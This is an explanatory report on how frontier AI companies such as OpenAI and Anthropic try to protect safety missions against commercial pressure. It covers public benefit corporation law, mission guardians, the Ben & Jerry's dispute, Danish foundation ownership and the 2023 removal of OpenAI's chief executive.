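# Safety missions and commercial incentives at frontier AI companies: what governance can secure and what depends on people

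## Why does a safety mission conflict with making money?

Frontier AI companies develop models that are among the most capable available. Some say they exist to make advanced AI safe or beneficial. This safety mission may require them to give up profit, which is why OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also with safety as its stated purpose. Both companies now depend on investors, customers and staff who gain when the company grows. Founders and lawyers have tried to protect safety missions with unusual boards, trusts, contracts and written policies. Legal scholars, investors and critics disagree about whether these measures can hold a company to its mission, or whether the result depends on who is in charge when the mission becomes expensive.

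One decision shows the difficulty. A company has finished training a model and could release it today, but its safety researchers want two more months of tests. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the delay would cost the company $3 billion and would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost the company $1 trillion and society as a whole $20 trillion. Then the expected benefit of waiting is:

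- for the company, 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- for society, 0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion

A company that maximises profit compares $1 billion with $3 billion and releases the model. Waiting would leave society $17 billion better off, even counting the company's $3 billion as a loss to everyone.

The safety mission conflicts with making money only if the tests cut the risk by between 0.015 and 0.3 percentage points. Above that range, the company would wait out of self-interest, and below it, society would want the release too. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster that finely, so the decision depends largely on whose estimate the company adopts, and the people who gain from a release have a reason to prefer the lower one.

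Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the word when he explained to TIME in 2024 why his company needed an unusual structure. He argued that markets handle many things well, but that AI brings risks to outsiders, including models that act on their own and threats to national security. Courts can make a company pay some of the cost afterward, but no more than the company has. In the example, that leaves other people to bear $19 trillion.

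### Where the pressure comes from

The $3 billion guess is plausible. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Two months at that rate bring in $13.5 billion, so the hypothetical delay would cost a little over a fifth of that.

Much of that revenue is already committed. Anthropic has agreed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, by the same Reuters count. It must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An agreement with the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX adds about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic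 AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic must pay these bills whether or not it has a new model on sale. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and, as thezvi points out, still held about $131 billion of it. But the commitments are several times larger, and only continued growth or new investors can cover them.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in an $81.3 billion offering, the largest on record. About $79.4 billion went to the company before fees and about $2 billion to existing holders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* identifies those holders as the seven co-founders. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each,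 and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took the rest. These shares generally carry no votes, but several of the buyers sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, so they gain from its expansion as both owners and suppliers.

Competition makes a delay more expensive. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that "there's a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model, which he weighed against the confidence that longer testing brings. Suppose that, of the $3 billion in the example, $2.4 billion is sales that competitors would take during the two months and only $0.6 billion is sales that nobody would make. If every competitor waited too, the company would lose just $0.6 billion, less than the $1 billion that waiting is worth to it. The same profit-maximising company would then run the tests, but it releases the model instead because it cannot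 count on its competitors to wait.

A rival can also weaken the moral case for waiting. If another company will release an equally dangerous model next week, one company's delay lowers the world's risk by less than 0.1 points. This is a real argument for release, but also a convenient one, because every company in the race can make it. People in the industry describe their position similarly. The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of a "race dynamic in the fog of war". thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators in on its own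 initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the flotation, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that a system is safe. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the company's response to a rival that does not wait would show which one it follows.

Customers can leave quickly. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its customer base has since broadened, but *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, from the Greek business site newmoney, reported that five customers still supplied 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised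 a related worry in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. American models have become more careful about dangerous questions, while freely available Chinese models will probably answer them, and she asked whether the American companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails".

Anthropic's new public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but a falling share price can still put pressure on managers, because a growing company pays its staff in shares and may have to sell more of them. The stock closed its first day of trading at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. If investors took a two-month delay as a sign of trouble and the shares fell by 1 per cent, the paper loss would be $17.5 billion, almost six times the $3 billion in the example. Staff, who hold an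 estimated $232 billion of equity, would share in that loss. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave NPR nearly the same example, a model held back "for a couple of months to do extra tests". He expects the stock to react to costly safety decisions and investors to push back.

Money and safety compete most visibly over release dates, but they also compete every week for computing power and staff. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, and its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The 6% figure is thin evidence because it covers only one week and leaves out researchers' time, but it suggests that a company can be sincere about safety and still put most of its resources into building the next model.

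### The case that commercial success serves safety

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur what he calls a race to the bottom, but he denies that the answer is to stay out of the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic sought a "middle way" by trying to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety.

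The argument that commercial success supports a safety mission is stronger than it may look. Research on the safety of the most capable models requires access to them, which costs billions. A company with a large market share can set an example that others notice, and governments listen to it. Some customers also want what safety researchers want. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises Amodei's argument that businesses look for models that are easy to control and understand, and that these qualities also help to avert disasters.

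In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He also says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the mission. Both claims are Amodei's account of his own company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds the record mixed, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

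For the middle way to work in the two-month example, waiting would have to earn the company more than $2 billion in trust, contracts and recruits, because the delay costs it $2 billion more than it saves. Buyers would therefore have to be able to tell a well-tested model from a well-advertised one, and to care about the difference. They plausibly do when the harm would fall on them, as when an AI agent deletes a client's files. It is much less clear that a software firm will pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon, and harms like that are the reason for having a safety mission.

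The company's presence must also slow the dangerous part of the race more than it speeds it up. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi argues that a company that races to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to set a good example leads others to copy the racing as well as the example. Amodei also allows that the example works to some extent from second place, which weakens the argument that a company needs to be first.

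Finally, the company has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety when the time comes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits Anthropic's founders and trustees with holding back a powerful model, Mythos, for several months in 2026, but he told NPR that they did so when they felt they were "leading the pack". If that is right, success does give a company room for caution, and a company that falls behind can lose that room just when its model is most dangerous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more critical. Even granting that Amodei's concern is genuine, he sees a handful of unconstrained companies in an outright race for customers and investors' cash, with Anthropic winning, and he objects to letting any of them police themselves. He thinks regulation has to change what the market rewards.

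### Who may decide, and for whose benefit

Company law determines who makes the two-month decision and whom they must serve. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its shareholders. They can still delay a model's release if they can defend the delay as good for the company in the long run. The duty constrains them more when someone offers to buy the company. In an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He said that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty.

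Founders who want a different result can put a nonprofit in charge. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors serve its stated purpose, so it can in principle tell a business it controls to forgo profit. OpenAI chose this structure and still uses an altered form of it. Founders can also use a purpose trust, whose trustees hold property for a purpose instead of for named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that pays nothing and lets trustees with no financial stake elect directors.

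Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public benefit written into their charters. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each deserves. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in balancing these interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Courts thus have little ground for second-guessing a board that has read the test results. In the example, a vote to wait two months and a vote to release today would each very probably be lawful. Owning stock does not in itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance,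 unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation.

Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a person whom the model might harm lacks standing, the legal right to bring the claim. In an unlisted PBC, the stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares, whereas a stockholder suing on behalf of a traditional corporation faces no minimum, according to a casebook on the H2O platform. In a PBC listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's flotation therefore made a suit far easier to start. At its last private valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Stockholders who sued would still have to overcome the deference to the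 board.

PBCs must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the company does not have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it. Israel told TIME that PBC status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

A company can also drop this status. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Musk's xAI adopted a public-benefit purpose under Nevada law in 2023 and dropped it in May 2024. But xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025. It now belongs to SpaceX. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of companies that never adopted such a purpose.

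| AI developer | Legal form | Formal control, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Listed Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board; the seven co-founders cast 50.1% of votes on most other matters |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company | The board of Google's parent, Alphabet, which shareholders elect; the founders' shares carry extra votes |
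| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed for-profit company | The board of SpaceX, whose chief executive is Elon Musk |
| Meta's AI work | Part of Meta, a for-profit company | Meta's board, which shareholders elect; Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes |

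## Why can a charter or contract not settle the conflict in advance?

Founders who distrust a future board could try to write the release decision into the charter, or into a contract with investors, before much money is at stake. In work that began in the 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained why any such document will be an incomplete contract, an agreement that leaves open what the parties must do in some situations that may arise.

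Charters and contracts have gaps partly because nobody can foresee everything. OpenAI's founders set down its purpose in 2015, seven years before it released ChatGPT, and they could hardly have listed the tests that a public chatbot would need. Even if they had listed many dangers, they might have missed the most important one.

A contract can also fail in a situation everybody foresaw, if nobody can prove the relevant facts to a court. Economists call facts that the parties know but cannot prove "observable but not verifiable". For example, two colleagues may both know that their team rushed a test, while a judge sees a finished report and two expert witnesses who disagree about it.

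In the release example, waiting costs $3 billion. That is worth it if the extra tests cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If they cut it by only 0.01 points, waiting is worth 0.0001 × $20 trillion = $2 billion, and the delay wastes $1 billion. A charter could require the company to wait whenever waiting is worth more to society than it costs. That clause gives the right answer in both cases, but a judge could not apply it without knowing which estimate is correct. Releasing the model at once without a disaster would not settle the question, because if disasters are rare, that outcome is likely under either estimate. It would take thousands of similar releases to tell a risk reduction of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. The people making the estimate also have a stake in it, though their interests differ. Safety researchers, for example, may prefer a high number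 because it makes their work look necessary.

Founders could use a cruder rule that a court can check, such as two months of tests before every release. In the example, society gains $17 billion from waiting when this reduces the risk by 0.1 points and loses $1 billion when it reduces the risk by 0.01 points, so the rule benefits society overall if more than one release in eighteen is of the first, more dangerous kind. But the company loses $2 billion on each dangerous release that it delays and $2.9 billion on each of the others. Its managers would always have a reason to drop the rule, or to meet it with two months of cheap, undemanding tests, whose quality a court would struggle to judge.

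Somebody therefore has to decide whatever the document leaves open. Grossman, Hart and Moore called this right residual control and argued that it is the most important thing an owner has. Who holds it also affects who will invest. A company that spends $10 billion on a data centre wants assurance that a board with no money at stake cannot leave the building idle, and it will ask for a veto, a lower price or a board seat. The theory generally favours giving control to the people whose investments matter most to the joint result. However, it covers only the parties to a bargain, which leaves out the people an unsafe model would harm.

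Public benefit corporation law is itself incomplete in this sense. The statute sets no weights for the interests that directors must balance, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found no court ruling that supplies them. The law in effect gives residual control to the board.

### How a mission weakens

A mission can survive gaps in a charter or contract, because the people who fill them may care about it. But in 2017 Hart and another economist, Luigi Zingales, described a process they called amoral drift, in which a company can abandon its social commitments even when its shareholders would rather keep them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning and applies it to AI companies.

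Suppose a listed company refuses to sell a profitable but harmful product, and its shares trade at $100 (the figures are again invented). A bidder who plans to sell the product offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by accepting. She might gladly give up that sum to keep the product off the market if the decision were hers alone. But there are a billion shares, so her refusal will almost certainly change nothing, and she does not feel responsible for the outcome. She sells, and so do others who think like her. A board that expects such a bid can keep the company independent only by selling the harmful product itself, to raise the share price before a bidder does. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can start selling the harmful product even without a bidder.

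Their remedies include social commitments in the charter, shares with extra votes and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. Each moves power from ordinary shareholders to a board or a controlling owner. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted measures of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that ordinary shareholders are a smaller danger than "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others who are not traditional shareholders but hold a large stake in future profits. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers and on a few technology giants for computing power, and either group can threaten to withdraw. The chapter's main evidence is that Microsoft and OpenAI's own staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 after the nonprofit board dismissed him.

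One episode is not enough to support the chapter's prediction that such structures "will continue to fail", but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic's stock market listing has probably strengthened it. A hostile bidder cannot buy Anthropic, because the founders hold a majority in most votes. But its staff can now see every trading day how a costly safety decision affects their savings.

### Who can change the promise

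A company can drift from its mission without changing the written text. Its owners can also rewrite the mission, so a written promise offers little protection if the rules make it easy to change.

Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, in May 2024. Nevada law had required an outsider to assess the company's effect on society and the environment every year, and xAI to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The Future of Life Institute notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission, whereas Delaware's has no such independent right.

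xAI made the change without announcing it, as MediaPost reported in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI for breaking what he described as its founding agreement. The repeal attracted so little notice that the Future of Life Institute's safety index still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in July 2025.

The public may not have lost much protection against unsafe models when xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. The company's registered purpose was scientific discovery and a deeper understanding of the universe, and it did not mention safety. But the status required a yearly assessment and let the attorney general sue, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company had to approve giving it up.

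Founders can make a promise harder to change by writing it into the charter. Managers can withdraw a blog post in an afternoon, but a charter amendment generally needs a vote of the board and the shareholders. Founders can also require a larger majority for amendments, or the consent of a trust or a public official. If a bare majority of shareholders can delete the two-month rule, it protects the public only as long as most shareholders are willing to bear its cost.

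A promise that nobody can change is risky because its writers could not foresee everything. A fixed two-month delay before release, for example, would also hold back a new model that fixes a serious flaw in one already on the market. A founder who wants some flexibility has to trust somebody to use it well.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

OpenAI and Anthropic gave part of that trust to mission guardians, people with the power to put the mission before investors' wishes. Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, examine guardians whom investors did not appoint and who choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves.

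The usual criticism is that such guardians will do too little. Nobody agrees on how to measure benefit to humanity, so a company cannot pay guardians for it the way it pays managers for profit. Guardians therefore have no financial reason to resist founders, investors and staff, who all have reasons to press them.

Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. If nobody can dismiss them, guardians can pursue an eccentric reading of the mission, or pursue a sensible one recklessly. Fried and Reiter do not count a loss to investors as a failure in itself, since a mission may require it. They reserve the term "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended.

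Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission clashed sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described the three as one spectacular failure, one meltdown and one company that had just filed to go public. Fried and Reiter trace the trouble at the first two to guardians whom investors could not remove, and they favour a termination clause like Anthropic's, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders end the guardians' powers. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do the public much good, because companies without guardians would quickly take up whatever the others declined.

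### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for profit and progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to close the deal.

Independent directors held nine of the eleven board seats, and Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one. The board had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of the brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive, controlled finance and operations, and had residual control over everything else that the agreement did not assign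 to the board.

For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008 by objecting that the closure would betray the mission.

The arrangement broke down over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. Campaigners had been pressing the board since about 2014 to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that it had not agreed to that promise. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories would in practice have meant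 leaving Israel.

The founding documents did not settle who was right. They allowed the mission to evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history, which Fried and Reiter describe as one of sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. They conclude that the boycott fell outside the mission, and they point out that the charter calls the mission "nonpartisan". But the same article of the charter refers to eliminating injustice in "international communities", which is roughly what the directors thought they were doing. Cohen and Greenfield's lawyers could hardly have anticipated this dispute in 2000.

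The reaction hurt Unilever more than Ben & Jerry's. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, and Israeli customers and Unilever shareholders brought class actions. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and the later departure of its chief executive, but these are weaker evidence. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and Business Insider, their source for the fall, attributed it to rising commodity prices. Reuters, their source for the departure, linked it to a failed takeover and the arrival of an activist investor.

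In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, by giving him the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. This let him sell in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's directors sued Unilever, and the two sides settled in December 2022 without resolving whether Unilever had been entitled to override the directors. Unilever agreed to provide some money for the directors' causes, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and to buy Palestinian almonds. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked the donations and their public statements. According to Fortune, Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism.

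Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's became part of a new listed group, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. Everybody had treated the independent directors as irremovable for 25 years, and it is still unclear whether the owner could lawfully use the bylaws to remove them.

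### Does the ice-cream case carry over to AI?

Fried and Reiter describe failures at two of three companies, and the one at OpenAI needs to be examined separately. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. These limitations don't make the argument wrong, but they leave it heavily dependent on the Ben & Jerry's case.

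The story supports a different lesson at least as well. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a Washington University Law Review article, locates the weakness in the parent company's unchecked power over its subsidiary. The article has a point about the outcome, since the directors failed in Israel because Unilever could give away the rights they wanted to withhold. With full control they might have cost Unilever just as much, but the sales would have ended, and by Fried and Reiter's own test the arrangement would then have worked as intended. Dividing control between a guardian with a vaguely defined mission and an owner who controls everything else makes a fight likely, and the owner will probably win it.

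The costs of a mistake also differ. When the guardians of an ice-cream company overreach, investors bear most of the loss. In the release example, an unnecessary delay wastes $1 billion, while a wrongly hurried release costs society $17 billion on average. Given those figures, the public should accept many unnecessary delays to secure a necessary one. Fried and Reiter write mainly about the risk to firms and investors, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's strong guardians are good for society.

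Part of their warning does apply to AI companies. A mission to benefit humanity is even vaguer than one to oppose injustice, so future guardians will have more room to read their own causes into it. Nobody on the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 could have guessed which cause their successors would choose. The arrangement also looked sound for two decades, which is longer than any AI company with guardians has existed.

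### What foundation-owned companies add

Self-appointed boards have controlled other companies for generations without anything like this. In Denmark, independent nonprofits own or control much of big business, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in the country, about 400 of which are significant company owners.

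*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term conduct in finance, investment and employment. Thomsen and colleagues attribute these differences to commitment, because the founder gives up ownership permanently, no heir can sell the company for personal gain, and nobody has a personal claim to the dividends.

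Results from elsewhere are mostly favourable too. Draheim and Franke (2017) compared German foundation-owned firms with similar firms and found that the foundation-owned firms financed themselves more cautiously but performed slightly worse financially. In a study across 28 countries, foundation-owned firms scored about 8 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, which one of the study's authors wrote. Some of the research in this field has an interested sponsor, the Carlsberg Foundation, whose *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to build an international database of foundation-owned companies.

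Some of the differences between foundation-owned companies and others may predate the foundations' ownership, because founders do not choose this form of ownership at random. A founder who permanently gives a company away was probably cautious with it before, and only a company that has done well has much for a foundation to preserve. Matching firms by size and industry removes some of this difference but does not account for the founders' characters. Foundations' charters also commonly require them to keep the company, so the finding that they are stable owners is close to true by definition.

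The lesson from these foundations is further limited because they exist chiefly to preserve a business, and Thomsen and colleagues measured how well they do that. An AI guardian, by contrast, may have to hold back the company's best product to protect people outside the company. Fried and Reiter make this point about the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose stated aims are to give the company a stable base and to use its dividends to fund medical research, hospitals and other good causes. Profit serves all of these aims. According to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, the business purpose usually dominates in practice even where a foundation also has philanthropic purposes.

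In the Danish record, guardians whom nobody can dismiss seem to behave well when they want roughly what investors want. This weakens the idea that guardians will misbehave merely because they can't be dismissed. The record also suggests that a company's patience depends on its finances. Companies that borrow little can afford a slow year, and no frontier AI company that depends on outside capital is in that position.

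### What founders can still decide

Founders cannot write down the right decision in advance, so they have to choose the conditions under which other people will make it. The Ben & Jerry's case shows why a guardian should have authority over a specific act. A charter that says no model goes on sale without a named committee's signature leaves less to argue about than one that makes the committee responsible for "safety" and the owner responsible for "operations". The owner will still try to influence the committee, but everyone will know that the decision to sign belongs to the committee.

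If the chief executive tells the committee that the risk reduction is 0.01 points, and it never learns that the safety team estimated 0.1, it will approve the release in good faith. To guard against this, founders can give the committee the right to see the original test results, meet privately with the researchers and consult outside experts whom the chief executive does not choose. These rights would not make the estimate verifiable in court, but a committee can act on evidence that would not satisfy a judge.

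Pay is harder to get right. A director with $10 million of stock loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 1 per cent. Taking away the stock removes that pressure but gives the director no reason to work hard at the mission. Founders have to rely on the director's conscience and reputation for that motivation, so they depend on choosing the right person.

Whoever can dismiss the guardians has final control over their decisions, so the removal rule matters as much as the guardians' powers. Fried and Reiter expect that investors who can remove guardians will do so only when the guardians act unreasonably, and will leave them alone when humanity is really at risk. But investors would first have to recognise the risk. In the release example, they would see a committee spending $3 billion of their money because of a risk estimate that nobody can prove, and they would have a strong incentive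 to believe the lower estimate.

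## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

OpenAI's investors could not dismiss the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company. On 17 November 2023 those directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. No other body responsible for protecting an AI company's mission has used its power so drastically. Many of the participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so it did not decide whose account of that week was true.

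### Control without ownership

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter for its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Typically, this would happen when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and other stakeholders that could compromise the mission.

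OpenAI began raising that money in 2019 through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, but below it investors gained from growth like any other shareholder. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $12 billion later, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment.

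Microsoft had no seat on the board, and most directors were independent and held no equity. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit and advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of the board could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. These directors were close to what Fried and Reiter call agents without principals.

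The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Three members left that year for unrelated reasons, after which four votes were enough. The remaining six were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the independent directors could dismiss Altman if all four agreed.

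### What the directors knew

The forum post *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". RTÉ reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, but in the deposition he described a shorter effort, in which the independent directors heard his concerns and then asked him for screenshots to support them.

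Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

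Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and some of the accusations were hearsay. For example, Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he did not check that with Brockman. He named colleagues in the memo who could say more, but did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

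Second-hand evidence can still be right, and Murati supported the main charge in her own testimony in 2026. In a recording quoted in Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, she said her concern was "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The independent directors had also dealt with Altman themselves. Toner testified that they acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman rejects this account. California Insider reported that he told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

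### From Friday to Tuesday

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman over a video call that he was dismissed. He had learned of it only minutes earlier. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no example. The board named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though it wanted him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft had received almost no notice.

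By Saturday investors were working for Altman's return, and the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had not settled terms. That weekend the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about the proposal, and that he did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who lead Anthropic. Sutskever opposed the merger but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Outsiders had known of the approach since 2023, but the account of how the directors reacted was new and rests only on Sutskever's memory.

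On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and the company said other OpenAI staff could join them.

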